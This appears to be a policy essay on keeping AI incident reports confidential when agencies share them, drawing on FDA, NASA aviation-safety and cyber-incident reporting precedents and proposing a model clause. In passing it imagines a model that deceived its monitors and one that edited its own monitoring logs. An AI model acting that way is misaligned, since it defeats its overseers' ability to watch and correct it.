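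The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) restated a general presumption that federal agencies may share information freely unless Congress passes a law that "leaves no doubt" that it intends to restrict sharing. The office thought the Trade Secrets Act too vague to qualify. It cited the Privacy Act as an example of clear wording, because that act forbids an agency to disclose personal records "to another agency" except in listed cases. An AI law should use those words to restrict sharing between agencies.

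The vehicle-safety clause might survive this stricter test, since Congress has reworded it so that the information "may be disclosed only in the following ways", according to the revision notes in the U.S. Code. A further exception now lets the Secretary disclose confidential information when necessary to carry out the law's basic safety purpose, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Information by the Secretary of Transportation*.

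### Drug makers' trade secrets

The federal drug law has a stricter rule. Section 331(j) of title 21 forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from revealing a trade-secret method or process to anyone except officials of its parent department and courts hearing cases under that law.

In 1988 the FDA's parent department asked whether the agency could show trade secrets to the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Another statute required every agency to give the auditor the information it needed. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *GAO Access to Trade Secret Information* (1988) that the drug law's confidentiality rule prevailed because it was more specific, and that the auditor was not among the recipients it allowed. Ten years earlier, Attorney General Griffin Bell had reached the same conclusion about congressional committees. Congress had rejected an amendment that would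 have added an exception for itself.

A closed list like this is easy to apply. An official can share a secret only with recipients on the list, and a general law on cooperation between agencies doesn't add anyone to it. But in 1988 the list excluded the people responsible for checking on the FDA. Congress has since barred officials from using the rule to withhold information from either House or its committees. An AI law should include those committees on the list from the start.

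The drug rule, section 331(j), also protects only trade-secret methods and processes. A developer's account of how a model deceived its monitors probably contains neither, so copying the rule into an AI law would leave most of an incident report unprotected. Under the regulation *Disclosure to other Federal Government departments and agencies*, the FDA may share its other confidential records with a federal agency that agrees in writing not to pass them on without permission. An AI law could require the same promise and add one about how the receiving agency will use the records, which the FDA's regulation does not mention.

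### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

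The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following April. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and many in aviation believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near-collisions. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell says the FAA had received no reports after six months. Connell later ran the system that replaced the programme. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that somebody else had to receive the reports.

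NASA, which has no power to fine a pilot or suspend a licence, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. The system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts.

The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip attached to the form. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy, and analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. In the early years, NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours and destroyed the original report after 45 days (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

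In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports that might identify anyone, and not to use them to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days and if they have had no violation in the previous five years.

The two exceptions to anonymity are reports of crimes, which NASA sends to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which it sends to the accident investigators and the FAA. NASA leaves the names on both. The FAA may also act on a violation it learns about from another source.

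The FAA writes that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and pilots would probably file fewer if they knew of a serious leak.

The FAA's promise of immunity has been less stable. In 1979, three years after the system began, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would end the immunity because it interfered with enforcement. After the aviation community protested, he settled for a compromise. His predecessor had made the promise in an agreement between two agencies, which is much easier to change than a statute.

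The system has also been short of money. Connell said in 2018 that its funding had been flat since 1997, even as reports increased. The FAA's *Business Rules* note that less than 20 percent of reports enter the database.

An AI law could adopt NASA's method almost unchanged for engineers' voluntary reports of near misses, since many people could have written any given report. The method would work badly for a developer's report of a serious incident, because the regulator needs to know which company to call and a theft of model weights would fall under NASA's exception for crimes. For those reports, only the early destruction of the original is worth copying.

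### The limits on use in the cyber-incident law

The 2022 law on cyber-incident reporting doesn't try to keep reports in one agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, any federal department may receive information that companies report to CISA. But it may use the information "solely" for listed purposes:

- Cybersecurity.
- Identifying a cyber threat or a security vulnerability.
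- Preventing or responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.
- Preventing or investigating serious threats to children.
- Preventing or prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident, and certain other offences.

The limits still apply after the information is shared, so a military department that receives a report could use it to protect its own network but not to choose a software supplier. Federal, state and local governments also may not regulate a company using information they obtained only from its report to CISA. This ban doesn't apply to a government that expressly lets companies meet its reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Governments may also use reports to help them write new cybersecurity rules.

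Some of the permitted purposes are loose. The law lets an agency use a report to identify a security vulnerability without requiring it to fix the vulnerability or warn anyone. An intelligence service that collects software flaws for its own hacking could claim this purpose. Its later use of a flaw would have to fit another purpose on the list, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out whether it did.

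The section has no penalty of its own for an official who breaks the limits on use, and it doesn't let a company sue. But a neighbouring law, which protects information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure, punishes wilful disclosure with a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

Nobody yet knows how well the limits work for compulsory reports. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on November 10 that the final CIRCIA rule was still under review at the White House, more than a year after the legal deadline. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

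### A model clause

A federal AI law could combine these devices in a clause like the one below. "The Office" is the civilian body that receives incident reports and internal-use risk summaries, and "report" means either document or any information taken from it.

1. Uses. A public body may use a report only to respond to the incident, to protect the public from similar dangers, to enforce this Act, or to investigate a crime that caused the incident. It may not use a report to choose or acquire AI models for itself, or to plan offensive operations.
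2. Recipients. The Office may disclose a report only to its own incident staff, courts hearing cases under this Act, committees of Congress, and named officials of CISA, the FBI or the Department of Health and Human Services who are working on the incident. Those officials must first agree in writing to obey this section and not to disclose the report to another agency.
3. Copies. Nobody may use a subpoena, warrant or court order to obtain a report from the Office, or the developer's own copy or drafts from the developer, except to prove that the report was false. Other records remain open to lawful demands.
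4. Deletion. The Office and every recipient must delete a report after two years, or when any case that relies on it ends, if that is later. The Office may keep a summary that does not identify the developer.
5. Log. The Office must record every request for a report, its purpose and the reply, and publish yearly totals for each agency.
6. Notice. The Office must tell the developer ten days before it sends a report to another agency. A judge may postpone the notice for up to 90 days if it would endanger someone or ruin an investigation.
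7. Penalties. An official who knowingly discloses or uses a report in breach of this section commits a felony and loses their post.
8. Lawsuits. A developer, or anyone whom a report identifies, may ask a court to stop a breach, order the deletion of copies and award damages.
9. Emergencies. If delay would create a specific and imminent danger of death, serious injury or major damage to critical infrastructure, the Office may at once send any federal agency the facts it needs to help. The Office must log the transfer that day and explain it to a judge within three days, who decides when to tell the developer. Paragraph 1 still applies.
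10. Other laws. No other law permits a disclosure or use that this section forbids unless it refers to this section by number.

Most of these provisions answer a failure that has already happened somewhere, and all of them have a price:

| Provision | Failure it would address | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Officials using answers for a new purpose, as with census transcripts in the 1917 draft cases | Investigators can't follow up evidence of unrelated crimes |
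| Recipients | Vague sharing clauses, such as SB 53's "the federal government" | The list may leave out an agency that turns out to be needed |
| Copies | The FTC's demand for St. Regis's census forms, which Congress answered with the 1962 amendment | People whom an incident injures can't use the developer's frankest account in court |
| Deletion | A later law opening old files, as in 1942 | Regulators lose detail that might reveal a slow trend |
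| Log | Wartime requests that left little trace | Staff time, and a record that could itself reveal secret investigations |
| Notice | Companies not knowing who has their reports, as in the Bureau of Mines case | Delay, and a warning to a developer that is under suspicion |
| Penalties | Officials giving way to pressure from other agencies | Nervous officials may refuse to share when they should |
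| Lawsuits | Rules that nobody outside government can enforce | Developers may sue to slow down a regulator |

Deletion is probably the hardest of these to justify. Two years may be too short for a technology whose dangers are poorly understood, and aviation researchers still learn from old reports. But NASA keeps the lessons after destroying the original reports, and the AI office could likewise keep its summaries. It would need to write them carefully, since a detailed summary of a famous incident identifies the developer even without naming it.

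The permission to investigate crimes needs the protection of paragraph 10. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2010 opinion on census records mentions a Patriot Act provision that allows wider sharing of intelligence-related information from criminal investigations "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The FBI might rely on that provision to pass a report about stolen model weights to an intelligence agency. A newer and more specific law that expressly restricted such sharing should prevail over it.

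The right to sue also has to extend beyond the developer, which may not want to quarrel with a government that buys its products. An engineer named in a report has different interests from the developer's. The public does too, but a court would probably not let an ordinary citizen sue over a company's report. That leaves congressional oversight and the published totals as the ways to detect a breach that suits both the company and the agency.

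Under this clause, CISA could receive the report about the model that edited its own monitoring logs but could not forward the report to a military unit that wanted such a model. California and New York could adopt most of the wording, but a state law would not block a valid federal subpoena. A state would have to rely mainly on the written agreement to restrict what a federal recipient does with the information.

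### If Congress changes its mind

Congress could repeal this clause at any time, and paragraph 10 wouldn't prevent it. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court explained that one Congress cannot force a later one to use particular words. A later law that plainly conflicts with the clause would override it, even without citing its section number.

The paragraph would be useful when the new law is vague. In a 1958 antitrust case that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, a federal court refused to order the Commerce Department to give the Justice Department census reports without "a clear Congressional grant". An agency refused this way has to ask Congress openly for the power. Legislators may still agree, as they did with the wartime repeal, but opponents get a chance to object.

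Deletion protects more reliably against a repeal, but it does not protect reports from the past two years, which a security agency would want most. Congress could also order the Office to stop deleting reports.

The drafters of an AI law can at least avoid putting an expiry date on its confidentiality clause, which would let the clause lapse without a vote to repeal it. Companies that share information about cyber threats under a 2015 law depend on Congress to keep renewing it. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure operators were asking in November 2026 for another ten years.

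### If agencies collect the facts themselves

Paragraph 3 leaves a developer's test results and internal messages open to subpoena, so a determined agency could learn much of what a report contains. Protecting the report may therefore seem pointless.

NHTSA made a similar argument in 1980, pointing out that the FTC could demand the same information from General Motors. The Office of Legal Counsel answered that General Motors could challenge a subpoena in court but might never hear about a transfer between two agencies. A large company would probably care more about that chance to object than about having to copy its files again. The firewall makes the second agency use its own legal powers, within their limits and usually with the company's knowledge.

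This reply works well for the FTC but fairly poorly for the National Security Agency, which can test models under voluntary agreements and collect intelligence in ways no company would notice. A firewall around reports can't control either activity. An AI law would also have to limit how agencies use test results, but rules on surveillance belong in other statutes.

An agency can also use a report to decide where to look. Suppose an official reads that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, and a month later the official's agency asks the developer for a demonstration. Paragraph 1 forbids that use, but the agency could say that it had heard about the model elsewhere. A possible remedy comes from criminal law, where prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must later prove that their evidence against that witness came from an independent source. A legislature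 could put the same burden on any agency that has received a report. Courts could apply this rule fairly easily to a prosecution, but much less easily to a classified purchase.

### If the report describes a real threat

Security agencies sometimes need these reports to protect the public, for example when a customer has used a model to design a pathogen or a foreign government has copied a model's weights. Strict walls can also discourage cooperation that the rules allow. In August 2001, FBI staff misread the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations and kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. Severe penalties and complicated exceptions could lead an AI regulator's staff to make the same mistake.

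The model clause covers the clearest cases without an emergency power. The FBI may receive a report of stolen weights to catch the thieves, and health officials may receive one about a pathogen. Paragraph 9 covers cases where ten days' notice is too long or the right agency isn't on the list. It requires a specific and imminent danger, which is narrower than the "risk to national security or public safety" in the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act. A penalty that applies only to knowing breaches should reassure an official who shares too much while honestly trying to save lives.

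The exception is least suited to dangers that build up slowly. An intelligence analyst might combine three minor reports from different companies with secret information and recognise a foreign operation that the Office could not see. But none of the three reports would describe an imminent danger, so the analyst would never receive them. The Office could send summaries without names and let the analyst ask for more under paragraph 1, but the important clue might be in a detail that the Office had removed. Congress could accept that loss or give a few cleared analysts access inside the Office, under the same rules as its staff. Those analysts would still remember what they had read when they returned to their own agencies, even if a rule required them to delete their records.

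The Office would also depend on the requesting agency to tell it how serious a threat was. If the military said classified intelligence showed an attack was coming, a civilian official would have little basis for refusing. The judge would hear the explanation up to three days later, without the developer present, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on security. If the judge found there had been no emergency, the court could order the agency to delete the report, but the agency's staff would already have read it. Similarly, ICE had the taxpayers' addresses for months before a court restricted their use.
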